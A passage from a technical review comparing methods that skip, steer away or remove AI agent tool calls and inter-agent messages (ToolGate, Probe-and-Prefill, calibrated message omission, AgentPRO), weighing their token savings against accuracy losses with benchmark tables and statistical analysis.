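The score, labeled "p(useful)" in the figure, overstates the chance that a call is useful, because the team weighted the rare positive labels to count as much in total as the negative ones. In one of the training sets, only 5.5% of the labels are positive, so the weighting multiplies the odds by about 17. If the gate trained on that set is otherwise well calibrated, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 5.5% chance that the call has a positive label, and 0.45 to about 4.5%. The executor therefore runs roughly those calls that the gate rates as more likely than average to be useful. This is why the gate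 still runs more than a third of the 30B agent's calls when only about one in twenty had a positive label.

The wording of the skip message may also matter. In all three examples, the same sentence follows the skip: "I already have enough evidence to answer the question." It is unclear from the figure whether the agent wrote it or the executor inserted it. If the executor inserted it, the agent is told that it has enough evidence, which nobody has checked, and not just that the call did not run. This encourages the agent to stop, so some of the savings might come from the message rather than the choice of calls to skip.

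### Accuracy, cost and calls

Liu and colleagues trained *cross-domain* gates on recorded runs from collections of image questions other than the five test benchmarks, using one collection for the 30B agent and six for the 235B agent. They trained *in-domain* gates on runs from the test benchmarks themselves. They then ran each gate live, so every skip affected what the agent did next.

| Agent | Gate | Average accuracy | Token cost | Calls run per question |
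|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | None | 70.83% | 100% | 2.73 |
| 30B | Cross-domain | 71.15% | 64% | 1.00 |
| 30B | In-domain | 72.48% | 67% | 1.02 |
| 235B | None | 75.22% | 100% | 1.34 |
| 235B | Cross-domain | 75.30% | 69% | 0.20 |
| 235B | In-domain | 73.90% | 63% | Not reported |

With its cross-domain gate, the 235B agent ran a tool about once every five questions, and its average accuracy did not change. Token use fell much less than the number of calls because the agent still had to read each question and write its reasoning. When the team raised the threshold until almost no calls ran, the 235B agent still used 64% of the original number of tokens.

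The changes in accuracy from the cross-domain gates are too small to mean much. The average gives each benchmark equal weight, so V\*Bench's 191 questions count for a fifth of it. Three more right answers there would raise the average by 0.31 points, almost the whole gain of the 30B agent, and one more would be enough for the 235B agent.

An unchanged average can also hide losses on individual benchmarks. With the cross-domain gate, the 235B agent's accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.7% on CV-Bench, but fell from 81.9% to 80.5% on HR-Bench-4k and from 78.2% to 77.0% on HR-Bench-8k. Each drop is about ten questions out of 800, which could be chance. Both HR-Bench benchmarks use very large images, though, where a crop or a text reader ought to help most. Someone using the agent to read small print would care more about these two results than about the average.

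Liu and colleagues tried five thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 on the 235B agent, and only the default of 0.5 matched the accuracy of the agent without a gate. The other four lost between 0.2 and 0.9 points, even though the two lower thresholds let more calls run. The match at 0.5 therefore looks more like random variation than evidence that 0.5 is the best setting. The gate seems to lower the larger agent's accuracy by between zero and one point while saving about 30% of its tokens.

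### Can skipping make an agent more accurate?

If some calls turn right answers wrong, skipping them should improve accuracy as well as save money. The best evidence for this is the 30B agent's in-domain gate, which raised accuracy by 1.65 points.

However, the team almost certainly trained the gate on the same questions they used to test it. Its training data came from 191 runs on V\*Bench, 800 on HR-Bench-8k and 1,919 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, which are the full sizes of those test sets. The training labels also depend on the correct answers. Liu and colleagues say the result does not show that the gate would work on unfamiliar kinds of question. The overlap is a bigger problem, because the result may not hold even for new questions from the same benchmarks.

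Memorised questions are probably not the main source of the gain. The team also trained versions of the in-domain gate on only some of its inputs:

| Inputs | Average accuracy | Token cost | Calls run per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 70.83% | 100% | 2.73 |
| Text only | 70.69% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Nine added numbers only | 71.81% | 69% | 0.97 |
| Tool's identity only | 72.14% | 75% | 1.34 |
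| All inputs | 72.48% | 67% | 1.02 |

The text-only version of the gate did slightly worse than having no gate. If the gate had memorised questions, this version should have done well, since the text contains the question.

The version that received only the tool's identity achieved 1.31 of the 1.65 points. With that input alone, the logistic regression can produce only six scores, one per tool, so it amounts to a fixed list of allowed and blocked tools. A developer could get the same effect by not giving the agent the blocked tools, which would also save it from writing calls that never run. The other inputs added 0.34 points of accuracy, which could be due to chance, and, more usefully, saved a further 8% of the original token cost.

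The 235B agent's in-domain gate lost 1.32 points, even though its training data came from the test benchmarks too. It did worst on large images, falling from 81.9% to 79.1% on HR-Bench-4k. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model makes few decisive calls and that text alone is not enough to identify them, so the gate learned accidental patterns and skipped calls that would have given the agent evidence it needed.

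Skipping tool calls can in principle improve accuracy, since the Visual Genome test shows that a false tool result can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The evidence that ToolGate does so is limited to one model and one training set, and most of its gain comes from blocking certain tools.

### Asking the agent to restrain itself

Liu and colleagues tried two prompts on the 30B agent as a simpler way to reduce unnecessary calls. In one, they told the agent to use tools sparingly and "only call a tool when you genuinely cannot answer from the image alone". This prompt reduced calls from 2.73 to 2.40 per question, token cost by 1%, and accuracy by a point.

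That average again hides large differences. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on HR-Bench-4k and 2.8 on HR-Bench-8k but fell by 5.8 on V\*Bench.

The other prompt asked the agent to report whether each call was worthwhile. With this prompt, the agent made 5.88 calls per question, more than twice as many as before, and its accuracy dropped to 60.0%.

The team compared both prompts with the in-domain gate, which was trained on the test benchmarks. The cross-domain gate is a fairer comparison, and it still beat both prompts on accuracy and cost. The team tested only two prompts, though, so a better one might exist.

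*When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) instead describes a training method that rewards a model only for image crops that it both needed and used. A comparison model had the same cropping tool and initial training data but was rewarded based on its final answer. On V\*Bench, the new method scored 2.1 points higher, with 1.78 calls per question instead of 2.50. Its rate of unnecessary calls was 31.4%, compared with 40.7% for the comparison model.

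If the model is trained to decide when to call a tool, the executor has nothing to skip, and the trace matches what the model asked for. But developers who use a model through an API often can't retrain it, whereas ToolGate needs no access to the model's internals. The team did use the probability of each answer letter to label ToolGate's training data, but the default label requires only the letter.

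### Would a cruder rule do as well?

Liu and colleagues do not report results for skipping the same number of calls at random, or for an agent with no tools. Without those comparisons, it is hard to tell how much the gate's choice of calls matters. *Learning What to Skip* (2026), which studies workflows in which several agents cooperate, does compare its learned rule with random and fixed-pattern skipping.

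ToolGate's highest threshold, 0.7, comes close to a test without tools. At that setting, the 30B agent ran 0.31 calls per question and scored 71.47%, higher than with every call allowed. The 235B agent ran one call for every twenty questions and lost less than a point. On these benchmarks, the agents' tool use added almost nothing to overall accuracy. An executor can then skip most calls with little loss of accuracy, even if it chooses poorly which ones to skip.

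The 30B agent gained another point when the threshold dropped from 0.7 to 0.5 and more calls ran. This is some evidence that the gate picks calls better than chance, though the result comes from the version of the gate trained on the test benchmarks.

Skipping is much riskier when the agent depends on its tools. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three language models school mathematics problems padded with related but irrelevant text. Agents with a calculator scored 14 to 33 points lower than the same models reasoning step by step without one, which at first sight supports ToolGate.

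But Zhang and colleagues also tested agents whose calculator calls returned a dummy result, which is roughly what an executor would produce if it skipped every call. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, scored 85.4% without tools, 52.1% with a working calculator and 30.6% with the dummy. Across the three models, replacing real results with dummies lowered scores by 21 to 28 points. The tool-calling procedure caused most of the harm, and the calculator's results made up for part of it. Once a model has started using a tool, withholding the results does not restore the performance it would have had without the tool.

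Unlike ToolGate, their gate adds tool calls. When an agent is about to finish, the gate predicts whether it has stopped too soon and, if so, makes it take one more step with a tool. This raised Qwen3-4B's score on held-out problems from 50.6% to 69.1%. The right gate depends on whether the agent more often makes unnecessary calls or stops too soon, so a developer would need to measure that first.

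### Calls whose value comes later

Suppose an agent must find the phone number on a van in a photo of a crowded street. It detects the van, crops the image around it, and reads the crop with OCR. Only the OCR call changes the answer from wrong to right, so the other two calls are labeled "skip", even though OCR could not have read the number without them. A gate trained on many such runs may block the detector, leaving the agent to run OCR on the whole image.

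Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the label misses delayed value, but they judged the gate by final accuracy in live runs, where a broken chain of calls would show up as a wrong answer. This is the right kind of test, and the accuracy figures limit how much damage the label can have done on these benchmarks. They don't show that the gate leaves chains intact, though. Some chains may have broken while other skips prevented mistakes, and if the tools add little overall, a broken chain reduces accuracy little.

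The label also seems to be a poor measure of usefulness. AUROC measures how well each version of the gate predicted the label. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive call ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The full gate reached only 0.66, the text-only version 0.64, and the version with only the tool's identity 0.57. Yet the text-only version led to less accurate answers than the identity-only version, 70.69% against 72.14%. If the label tracked usefulness closely, the text-only version should have produced the better answers, because it predicted the label better.

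The problem would be worse for an agent that does more than answer questions. ToolGate uses only perception tools, and each question has one correct letter, so the only purpose of a call is to help choose that letter. The refund agent's payment and email would both get the label "skip" because neither changes the agent's answer, and the required policy check usually would too, for the same reason. Measuring live accuracy would not reveal these mistakes if the benchmark graded only the agent's final message.

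## What a wrong skip costs: Probe-and-Prefill and tested omission

ToolGate could skip most calls with little loss because its agent's tools added almost nothing to overall accuracy, so it is a poor test of how much harm a false skip does. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which some tasks are close to impossible without a tool. On this benchmark, Probe-and-Prefill, the paper's method for discouraging unnecessary calls, cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 points.

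### Tasks that do and don't need a tool

The benchmark, When2Tool, dates from May 2026 and has 18 environments, each with a few tools and a set of tasks for them. In 15 environments, a task is a single question. In the other three, it is a chain of three steps, each of which needs the answer to the one before. Sun and colleagues sorted the environments into three categories, according to what the model has to judge about its own abilities:

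| Category | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Can it compute this? | 20 + 20 | Multiplying two 12-digit numbers |
| Does it know this? | The year of the first Moon landing | The year of a treaty that the team made up |
| Can it follow the steps reliably? | The output of `print(2+3)` | The output of a program that repeats a calculation 20 times |

Medium tasks fall in between, such as giving the year of the Treaty of Tordesillas.

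To check the difficulty levels, the team had six models answer without tools. On average, they got 69.4% of easy tasks right, 54.4% of medium tasks and 15.5% of hard ones. The levels don't suit every model, though, as Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, got only 37.0% of the easy tasks right.

The tools run locally and change nothing outside the test, so a false skip costs one wrong answer at most.

### Steering the model before it writes a call

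Probe-and-Prefill acts on the model, before there is any call for an executor to run or skip:

1. The team has the model attempt 900 training tasks without tools. If it gets a task wrong, they label the task as needing a tool.
2. For each task, they record the model's *hidden state* at the end of the prompt, meaning the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes the text. For a 4-billion-parameter model, there are 94,720 of these numbers across all its layers.
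3. They fit a *linear probe*, which is a logistic regression like ToolGate's, to predict the label from the hidden state.
4. On a new task, the probe gives a probability that the task needs a tool. If this is below a threshold, 0.5 in the main results, the harness begins the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it begins the reply with "I need to use a tool for this question."
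5. The model continues from that sentence, and can still go against it.

The probe predicted the labels well, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 depending on the model. ToolGate's best AUROC was 0.66, though its tasks and labels were different. Unlike ToolGate, the probe needs the model's hidden state, which developers usually can't get through an API.

Sun and colleagues conclude that models encode when they need a tool but do not act on that information. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) supports this conclusion and reports that a linear probe can often predict the need for a tool, but that the models' decisions did not match that need in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic cases.

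"Know" may be too strong, because the probe may partly be detecting questions that look difficult. The hard tasks contain very long numbers and invented names. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a second probe just to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. With a similar number of calls, the agent scored 82.2% using that probe and 84.8% using the original. The original probe seems to detect more than difficulty, but the gap is small.

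A mistake is harder to find afterwards than a false skip by an executor, because the model never writes the call. The trace contains only a sentence that the harness wrote at the start of the model's reply, with no call or skip message. Unless the harness marks that sentence, someone reading the trace will mistake it for the model's own judgement.

### The average and the six models behind it

The 38% and the 1.7 points are averages over six models, and the results for individual models vary a great deal:

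| Model | Accuracy by default | Accuracy with Probe-and-Prefill | Reduction in calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.4% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 90.1% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 88.3% | 34% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost almost ten points of accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B gained five, but probably not because the probe's skip decisions were good. The model's accuracy stayed between 88% and 89% at every threshold, and Sun and colleagues found that it mostly did not follow the steering sentence. Without that gain, the average loss would be about three points.

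The threshold matters too. At 0.3 instead of 0.5, Qwen3-32B made 38% fewer calls than by default and lost only 0.9 points. A developer would have to find the right threshold for each model.

The simplest alternative is to change the prompt. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly saved about as many calls as the probe did, but accuracy fell by 8.4 points, five times as much as with the probe.

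Prompting the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool was even worse for the two Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it generated text saying it would call a tool but never produced a valid call.

Qwen3-4B scored 87.1% at about 0.76 calls per task when it was asked whether it could solve each task without tools and then steered by its answer. With the probe, it scored 90.4% at the same number of calls. Fine-tuning the model on 6,000 examples of good decisions didn't reduce its calls.

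### Why hard tasks lose more accuracy per saved call

Sun and colleagues divide the accuracy lost by the number of calls saved. Their figures, averaged over the six models, translate into correct answers lost for every 100 calls saved:

| Method | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use sparingly" prompt | 11 | 17 | 32 |
| The same prompt, with reasoning first | 9 | 19 | 35 |
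| Prompt forbidding tools | 25 | 37 | 60 |
| Probe-and-Prefill | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The prompts do the most harm on hard tasks because the models can rarely do those tasks without tools. A model that drops a call on an easy task will probably still get the answer right, but on a hard task it almost certainly won't, so the call has a much higher value of information. The "use sparingly" prompt saved fewer calls on hard tasks (0.35 per task) than on easy ones (0.55), so the models were somewhat selective, but they still dropped far too many of the calls they needed.

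The probe's wrong skips do the most harm on medium tasks. The probe makes more mistakes there because the model might or might not get a medium task right, whereas hard tasks are usually easy to recognise.

Even this pattern doesn't hold for every model. On hard tasks, Qwen3-32B lost about 20 correct answers per 100 saved calls with the probe and 17 with the "use sparingly" prompt.

### Fewer web searches

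Sun and colleagues also tried the method on Search-o1, a framework that lets a model search for information while answering general-knowledge questions. They used Qwen3-4B and six sets of questions, and trained a new probe on half of each set. The best result was on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining two facts. Searches fell by 56%, from 670 to 297, and accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%, or seven more correct answers out of 250.

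This result looks better than it is because the team chose the best threshold for each set using the test questions themselves. Also, with the threshold fixed at 0.5, accuracy on another set, TriviaQA, fell from 69.6% to 60.4%.

A much simpler method, telling the model in the prompt that tool use was mandatory, avoided nearly as many searches. With this prompt, the model made 312 searches on 2WikiMultihopQA and scored 36.0%. On HotpotQA, the prompt cut searches by 54% with no change in accuracy. It is surprising that requiring tool use reduced it, but this suggests that many of the default searches were repeats that almost any firm instruction would have stopped.

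### Omitting another agent's message

Probe-and-Prefill gives no assurance about how often it will be wrong on new tasks. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical test to provide that assurance. Its system skips messages from one agent to another, and none of its experiments uses tools. The decision is similar, however, because the system can either wait for more information or answer without it.

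In the main experiments, a helper model writes background knowledge about a multiple-choice question, and a receiver model reads it and answers. In another version, the helper passes on its *KV cache*, the internal data a model stores about text it has processed. Producing this cache takes less time than writing a message.

Before the helper starts, a probe measures the receiver's confidence, using the probability that the receiver gives to its most likely option. If the receiver is confident enough, it answers alone. Li and colleagues choose the confidence threshold as follows:

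1. They fix 20 candidate thresholds in advance, one of which always skips the message.
2. They run a separate set of calibration questions both with and without the message. For each threshold, they count the questions it would skip (*n*) and how many of those answers change when the message is missing (*k*).
3. They accept a threshold only if P(Binomial(*n*, 0.05) ≤ *k*) ≤ 0.001. In other words, if the true rate of changed answers were 5%, there would be at most a one-in-1,000 chance of seeing so few changes.
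4. They use the accepted threshold that skips the most messages. If none passes, the system always waits for the message.

In one case, 18 answers changed out of 1,064 skipped questions, and the threshold passed easily. Even with no changed answers, a threshold needs at least 135 skipped questions to pass. Across all 20 candidate thresholds, the chance of accepting any whose true rate of changed answers is 5% or more is at most 2%.

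The team then tested the accepted policies on new questions, requiring the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of changed answers to stay below 5%. All eleven tests met this requirement. In a later test, for example, 5 of 798 skipped answers changed, with an upper bound of 1.46%.

Only 8 of the 18 main combinations of models and questions had a threshold that passed. The test also failed on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, where the receiver had already worked out a number by the time the probe measured its confidence, so it was confident whether or not the number was right.

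### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee applies only while new questions come from the same mix as the calibration questions. It also covers only the prompt, models and answer-extraction program that the team tested. One policy passed with the team's own extraction program, but with another, 5.2% of its skipped answers changed. Li and colleagues recommend recalibrating even when an operator starts processing questions in larger batches, because larger batches can alter some answers.

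The method must also be designed without the calibration questions. Three of the team's policies don't meet this requirement, because the team used the same questions to choose its measure of confidence. The evidence for those three comes from the later checks on new questions.

The 5% applies to all changed answers, whether or not they are wrong. The test can therefore be run without knowing the correct answers, but it treats the full system as the standard even when that system is wrong. *Learning What to Skip* points out that a skip that preserves the full workflow's result may preserve a mistake. Every KV-cache message that passed the test made the receiver less accurate, so an operator who knew the correct answers would remove those messages altogether.

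Where a message helps, a 5% limit may be too loose. If a system skips 77% of messages and 5% of those answers change for the worse, it loses 3.9 points of accuracy. In one of the experiments, the message raised accuracy by only 3.8 points.

Li and colleagues therefore added a second test, which limits the number of correct answers lost. People need to check only the skipped questions whose answers changed. They tried the test on a three-agent system in which a verifier receives two relevant facts and writes a message based on them. They had to check 40 of 3,000 calibration questions. On 2,000 new questions, the system skipped the verifier 39.9% of the time and lost 5 correct answers, keeping 12.55 of the 12.80 percentage points of accuracy that the verifier added.

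That is a good result for the test, but not necessarily for the system. When the team gave the two facts directly to the answering model, it scored 93.2%, while the full system scored 77.5% and took about ten times as long.

### When a skip saves time

A probe takes time on every question, including those that still wait for the message. Li and colleagues give the average saving per question as

saving = skip rate × saving per skip − probe cost.

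Skipping therefore pays only if the skip rate is higher than the probe cost divided by the saving per skip.

In a test with two 32-billion-parameter models, the system skipped 75% of messages. Each skip avoided about 1,960 milliseconds of work, and the probe took about 93 milliseconds. The formula gives a saving of 0.75 × 1,960 − 93, or about 1,377 milliseconds, which matches the measured drop in average time per question from 2,441 to 1,064 milliseconds.

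The result was much less favourable on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions from 14 subjects. With smaller models and KV-cache messages, the system skipped 37.5% of messages in a sample of 128 questions. The team's figures imply that each skip avoided about 138 milliseconds of work, while the probe took 46 milliseconds. The system therefore had to skip 33% of messages to break even, and its expected saving at 37.5% was only about 6 milliseconds. The measured saving was 8 milliseconds, with a confidence interval from −20 to 44, so skipping may have made the system slower. On all 2,641 questions, using different hardware, skipping saved 23 milliseconds.

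Skipping written messages on the same 128 questions saved 346 milliseconds on average. But for most questions, the system still had to wait for the message as well as run the probe, so the typical question took about 41 milliseconds longer. A user who asks mainly difficult questions would notice only the delay.

Probe-and-Prefill hardly has this problem. Its probe uses numbers that the model computes anyway, and adds less than a millisecond.

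The formula leaves out the cost of mistakes. For a tool call, a fuller version would be

net saving = skip rate × (saving per skip − share of skips that are false × cost of a false skip) − gate cost.

Suppose a shop's refund agent saves half a cent each time it skips a policy check, and a false skip leads to a $60 refund the shop did not owe. Even if the gate is free, skipping pays only if fewer than one skip in 12,000 is false. If 1% of skips are false, the shop saves half a cent per skip but loses an average of 60 cents.

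### A 1% error rate over 50 calls

An agent may make dozens of calls in one task, so a small error rate per call adds up. Suppose the executor has a 1% chance of falsely skipping each call, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false skip in 50 calls is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395,

or about 39.5%. To bring this down to 1%, the executor would need an error rate of about 0.02% per call, or one in 5,000.

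The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a gate that misjudges a tool once will probably misjudge it again in the same task. In the extreme case, 1% of tasks would lose all 50 calls and the rest would lose none. If false skips never occurred together, half of all tasks would lose one call. The average is half a false skip per task in every case, so a developer can't use it to predict how many tasks will be affected.

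The average also doesn't reflect which calls the executor skips. Suppose an agent makes 990 searches and 10 refunds. A gate has the same 1% error rate whether it wrongly skips 10 searches or all 10 refunds. Skipping the searches may make a few answers worse, but skipping the refunds leaves ten customers without their money.

In a milder example from Li and colleagues, skipping the KV-cache message on MMLU-Pro changed 37 of 1,069 answers (3.5%), which is within the limit. But it changed 12 of the 72 engineering answers (17%). When the team required each subject to pass the test separately, the share of skipped questions fell from 40.5% to 11.1%.

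Separate testing is even harder for a rare and costly action. To show by the same test that fewer than one skip in 1,000 is false, a shop would need about 6,900 skipped calls with no errors. It would also have to compare payment records as well as the agent's answers. A shop with few refunds may never collect that much evidence, and is better off bypassing the gate and running every refund call.

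## AgentPRO: removing calls whose results are already known

If an executor can establish that it already has a call's result, it can skip the call without predicting whether the result will matter. *AgentPRO* (Ren and Wang, 2026) describes a system that does this. The system treats an agent's workflow as a program to optimise, and removes work only when certain conditions hold. In the main test, the agent used 41.85% fewer tokens and completed 110 of 115 tasks. Nearly all the saved tokens were input to the model, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from skipped calls.

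The approach comes from compilers, which translate source code into a form that a computer can run. If a program computes `b * c` twice and neither number changes in between, a compiler can compute the product once and reuse it. It can also leave out a computation whose result the program never uses. It makes either change only if it can establish that the program will still do the same thing.

### Calls inside a program

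AgentPRO's agent first draws up a plan in stages, such as logging in and collecting playlists. For each stage, the model writes a short Python program that calls the apps it needs, instead of writing one tool call at a time. One program may make dozens of calls in a loop. The results go to the program, and the model receives only what the program passes on.

This lets the executor inspect the code before running it and determine where each result goes. In the ordinary agent loop, the executor receives a call but has no information about how the model will use the result.

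Before a run, AgentPRO can merge stages so that the model writes the code for several at once. During the run, it checks each new program and each read, using fixed rules rather than a language model. Between runs, it records which choices worked.

### Three rules and their conditions

| Rule | What it removes | Conditions | Built? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent-read elimination | A read whose result the current run already has | Same interface, arguments and authorisation; unchanged state; a result that is still fresh | Yes, for a limited set of reads |
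| Dead-operation elimination | An operation whose result nothing uses | No side effects, and the optimiser knows everything that could use the result | Only proposed in general form |
| Verified boundary elimination | A turn in which the model only confirms that a stage is finished | A check on the new result shows that the stage met its goal | Yes |

If AgentPRO cannot establish a condition, the original work goes ahead, so an unnecessary call may run. ToolGate skips calls based on their predicted value, so it may instead skip one that the task needed.

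Whether two reads are equivalent depends partly on authorisation, because the same request can return different data to different accounts. The prototype identifies a saved result by the operation, its arguments, the request method and the scope of the data. It reuses results only from GET requests, the standard web requests for fetching data, and gives the program a copy so that later changes can't corrupt the original. Locus, which Oracle intends for writes, matches only the tool's name and arguments.

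Verified boundary elimination removes a model turn but no tool call. After a program logs in to an app, for example, the agent would normally go back to the model to confirm that the stage is complete. AgentPRO checks this itself and moves on. It doesn't accept a success code alone as proof, which is sensible because commands like `rm -i` can report success without doing anything.

Some of the prototype's other rules also do not change tool calls. *Context projection* removes irrelevant examples from the prompt. *Observation binding* supplies a fact already established in the run, so the agent doesn't have to request it again.

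Ren and Wang also propose a general record of data versions and side effects, and a way to choose rules by their expected savings. They have built neither, so the prototype can apply its rules only where it includes specific knowledge of the app.

### Same arguments, different answer

Two identical reads can return different results, as with the repeated job-status checks in Locus. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming agent that reads a file, patches it and reads it again. Both reads use the command `cat foo.py`, but a cache that compares only the tool and arguments would return the file's old contents the second time. The agent might then conclude that its patch had failed.

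TVCACHE reuses a result only if the whole sequence of earlier calls matches one it has already recorded. It is used to train agents, where many copies attempt the same task and repeat each other's first steps. Results were reused for up to 70% of calls, and the median time per tool call fell by a factor of up to 6.9, with no loss in what the agents learned.

Such a strict rule is less useful within a single run. A repeated call always has a longer history than the first one, so the two histories never match unless the system ignores calls that change nothing. TVCACHE can ignore these calls if the developer marks the tools that make no changes.

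The rule also assumes that only the agent changes the data. On Spotify, anyone with the link to a collaborative playlist can add or remove tracks. An agent could read the playlist, change nothing, and have an outdated copy a minute later. An executor that reuses the copy needs to limit how old it can be or check the playlist for changes. Ren and Wang tested AgentPRO on a simulated Spotify, where this is presumably less of a problem.

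The executor also needs information about which calls have side effects, or it may reuse a saved result that is out of date. Tools' own labels are unreliable, and the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol note that many servers ship without them. The maintainers also distinguish hints, which remain useful when some are wrong, from contracts, which something must enforce. Reusing the results of read calls safely requires a contract, which AgentPRO's playlist rule gets from a fixed version of one app's interface. Someone would have to repeat that work for another app.

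### Four playlist reads

In Ren and Wang's example, a user asks for the four most-played R&B songs across their Spotify song, album and playlist libraries.

1. The agent logs in and collects the three libraries. The playlist library already contains the identifiers of the songs in each playlist.
2. To rank the songs, the model writes a program that fetches playlists again with four `show_playlist` calls. The program extracts the song identifiers and adds them to a *set*, a collection with no order and no duplicates.
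3. Before running the program, AgentPRO analyses the code. It finds that the program uses each playlist only for its song identifiers, and uses those only to build the set.
4. AgentPRO checks that the saved identifiers are complete and current, and that they belong to the right account.
5. It replaces the four calls with a local lookup. If the lookup has no entry for a playlist, the program makes the original call.
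6. The program builds its set and fetches the details of 79 songs. These reads remain, because the agent needs the details to rank the songs and does not have them yet.

The lookup is not a full copy of what `show_playlist` returns. It contains only the identifiers, so it is a safe replacement only if the program needs nothing else. AgentPRO therefore keeps the original call if it finds a use that it doesn't recognise. The examples below illustrate the kinds of code that its check accepts or rejects:

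| What the program does with the playlist | Does the lookup replace the call? |
|---|---|
| Adds the song identifiers to a set | Yes |
| Keeps the first ten songs in order | No, because the lookup is only valid where order doesn't matter |
| Reads the playlist's description | No, because the lookup contains only identifiers |
| Saves the whole response for a later stage | No, because a later program may need other parts of it |
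| Edits the response | No, because the program is treating it as more than a source of identifiers |
| Gives the response a second name that the check can't follow | No, because there may be uses that the check has missed |

The program can't detect the replacement, because it gets the identifiers in the form it expects. This is harmless as long as the conditions actually hold. AgentPRO keeps a log of tool events and cache hits, which an investigator could use to find reused reads.

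Whether the rule applies depends on how the model happens to write its code. Ren and Wang ran the task ten times with each of four versions of the system, two of which checked the generated code. In the 20 attempts with those two versions, the playlist rule applied three times and removed 12 reads. In one other case, a program repairing an earlier error reused the results of four identical reads. If every attempt made about 79 song-detail reads, the checks removed about 1% of all reads.

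| Version | Median tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stages | 21,071 | 10.48 s |
| Merged stages | 17,419 | 8.65 s |
| Merged stages and code checks | 17,335.5 | 8.30 s |
| The same, with interface names from earlier runs | 12,920 | 8.34 s |

All 40 attempts succeeded. Merging stages helped because the model wrote one program to collect all three libraries instead of a separate program for each, and so needed the shared instructions only once. Giving the model the names of six useful interfaces from earlier runs saved it from searching the documentation.

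The code checks made a difference of 83.5 tokens, or 0.5%, which could easily be chance. AgentPRO removed a read only after the model had written the code for it, so removing the read didn't save those tokens. But AgentPRO removed so few reads that the test could hardly have detected a benefit.

### Finding calls whose results go unused

Dead-operation elimination could remove far more calls. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fix software, operate a terminal and search documents, and found that 36% of tool outputs were never used. They counted an output as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a file path or a number. The 36% figure probably overstates the waste, because a search that finds nothing can determine the agent's next step without giving it any value to repeat.

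*CARE-PO* (2026) reports an even higher share. A language model judged 61% of a 9-billion-parameter agent's calls to be removable, including calls that the agent could have merged with a neighbouring one. The model's judgment alone does not satisfy AgentPRO's conditions for removing a call.

The larger problem is that both figures rely on hindsight. When an executor receives a call in the ordinary agent loop, the messages that might use its result don't exist yet. AgentPRO can inspect the rest of the current program, but a later prompt or a final check may still depend on the result. This may be why AgentPRO's general form of the rule remains a proposal.

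Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, built a version that works on recorded traces. In their simulated office, each tool declares whether it reads or changes data, and which data. Moving a meeting, for example, counts as a write to that calendar event. A second read of the event is redundant unless a write came between the two reads. Their optimiser also removes reads whose results no later call or answer uses, such as opening an email that turns out to be irrelevant.

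AgentPRO never removes a write, though it may merge several into one call. After each change, it replays the trace and keeps the change only if the final state is the same and there are no new errors. These and other rules cut the average trace from 4.52 calls to the optimal 2.11. However, the team had added the unnecessary calls to the traces themselves, so real agents may not offer the same savings. Kovalenko and Redchych use the shortened traces to train models, and don't skip calls during a live run.

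Comparing final states can also fail to show that a call is required, such as the refund agent's policy check for a customer who is entitled to the refund. The optimiser would remove the check unless a later step used the policy's contents or the developer had marked the check as required.

### The results on 115 tasks

Ren and Wang's main evaluation uses AppWorld, which *ProST* (2025) describes as a set of nine simulated everyday apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify. A task takes 9.8 calls on average, and a program grades it by checking the final state of the apps' database. This check would detect a missing payment even if the agent reported making it.

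Ren and Wang tested two versions of AgentPRO on the 115 tasks that an ordinary agent had already solved, out of 168 in one of AppWorld's standard test sets. The automatic version uses simple rules to decide which mechanisms to enable for each task, and the always-on version enables all of them.

| | Ordinary agent | Automatic AgentPRO | Always-on AgentPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 115 | 110 | 107 |
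| Average tokens | 180,380 | 104,890 | 108,830 |
| Token saving | – | 41.85% | 39.67% |
| Average time | 35.28 s | 32.95 s | 33.88 s |
| Time saving | – | 6.61% | 3.97% |

The ordinary agent has a perfect score because Ren and Wang kept only the 115 tasks it had solved. It probably solved some of them by luck and would probably have failed a few on a second run. AgentPRO also had no chance to solve any of the 53 tasks that the ordinary agent had failed.

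Chance can change an agent's score considerably. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran a programming benchmark ten times with each of several agents. Each agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Some variation remained at temperature 0, the setting Ren and Wang used, which should make a model's output repeatable. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of web-development tasks changed between pass and fail across two identical runs at temperature 0.

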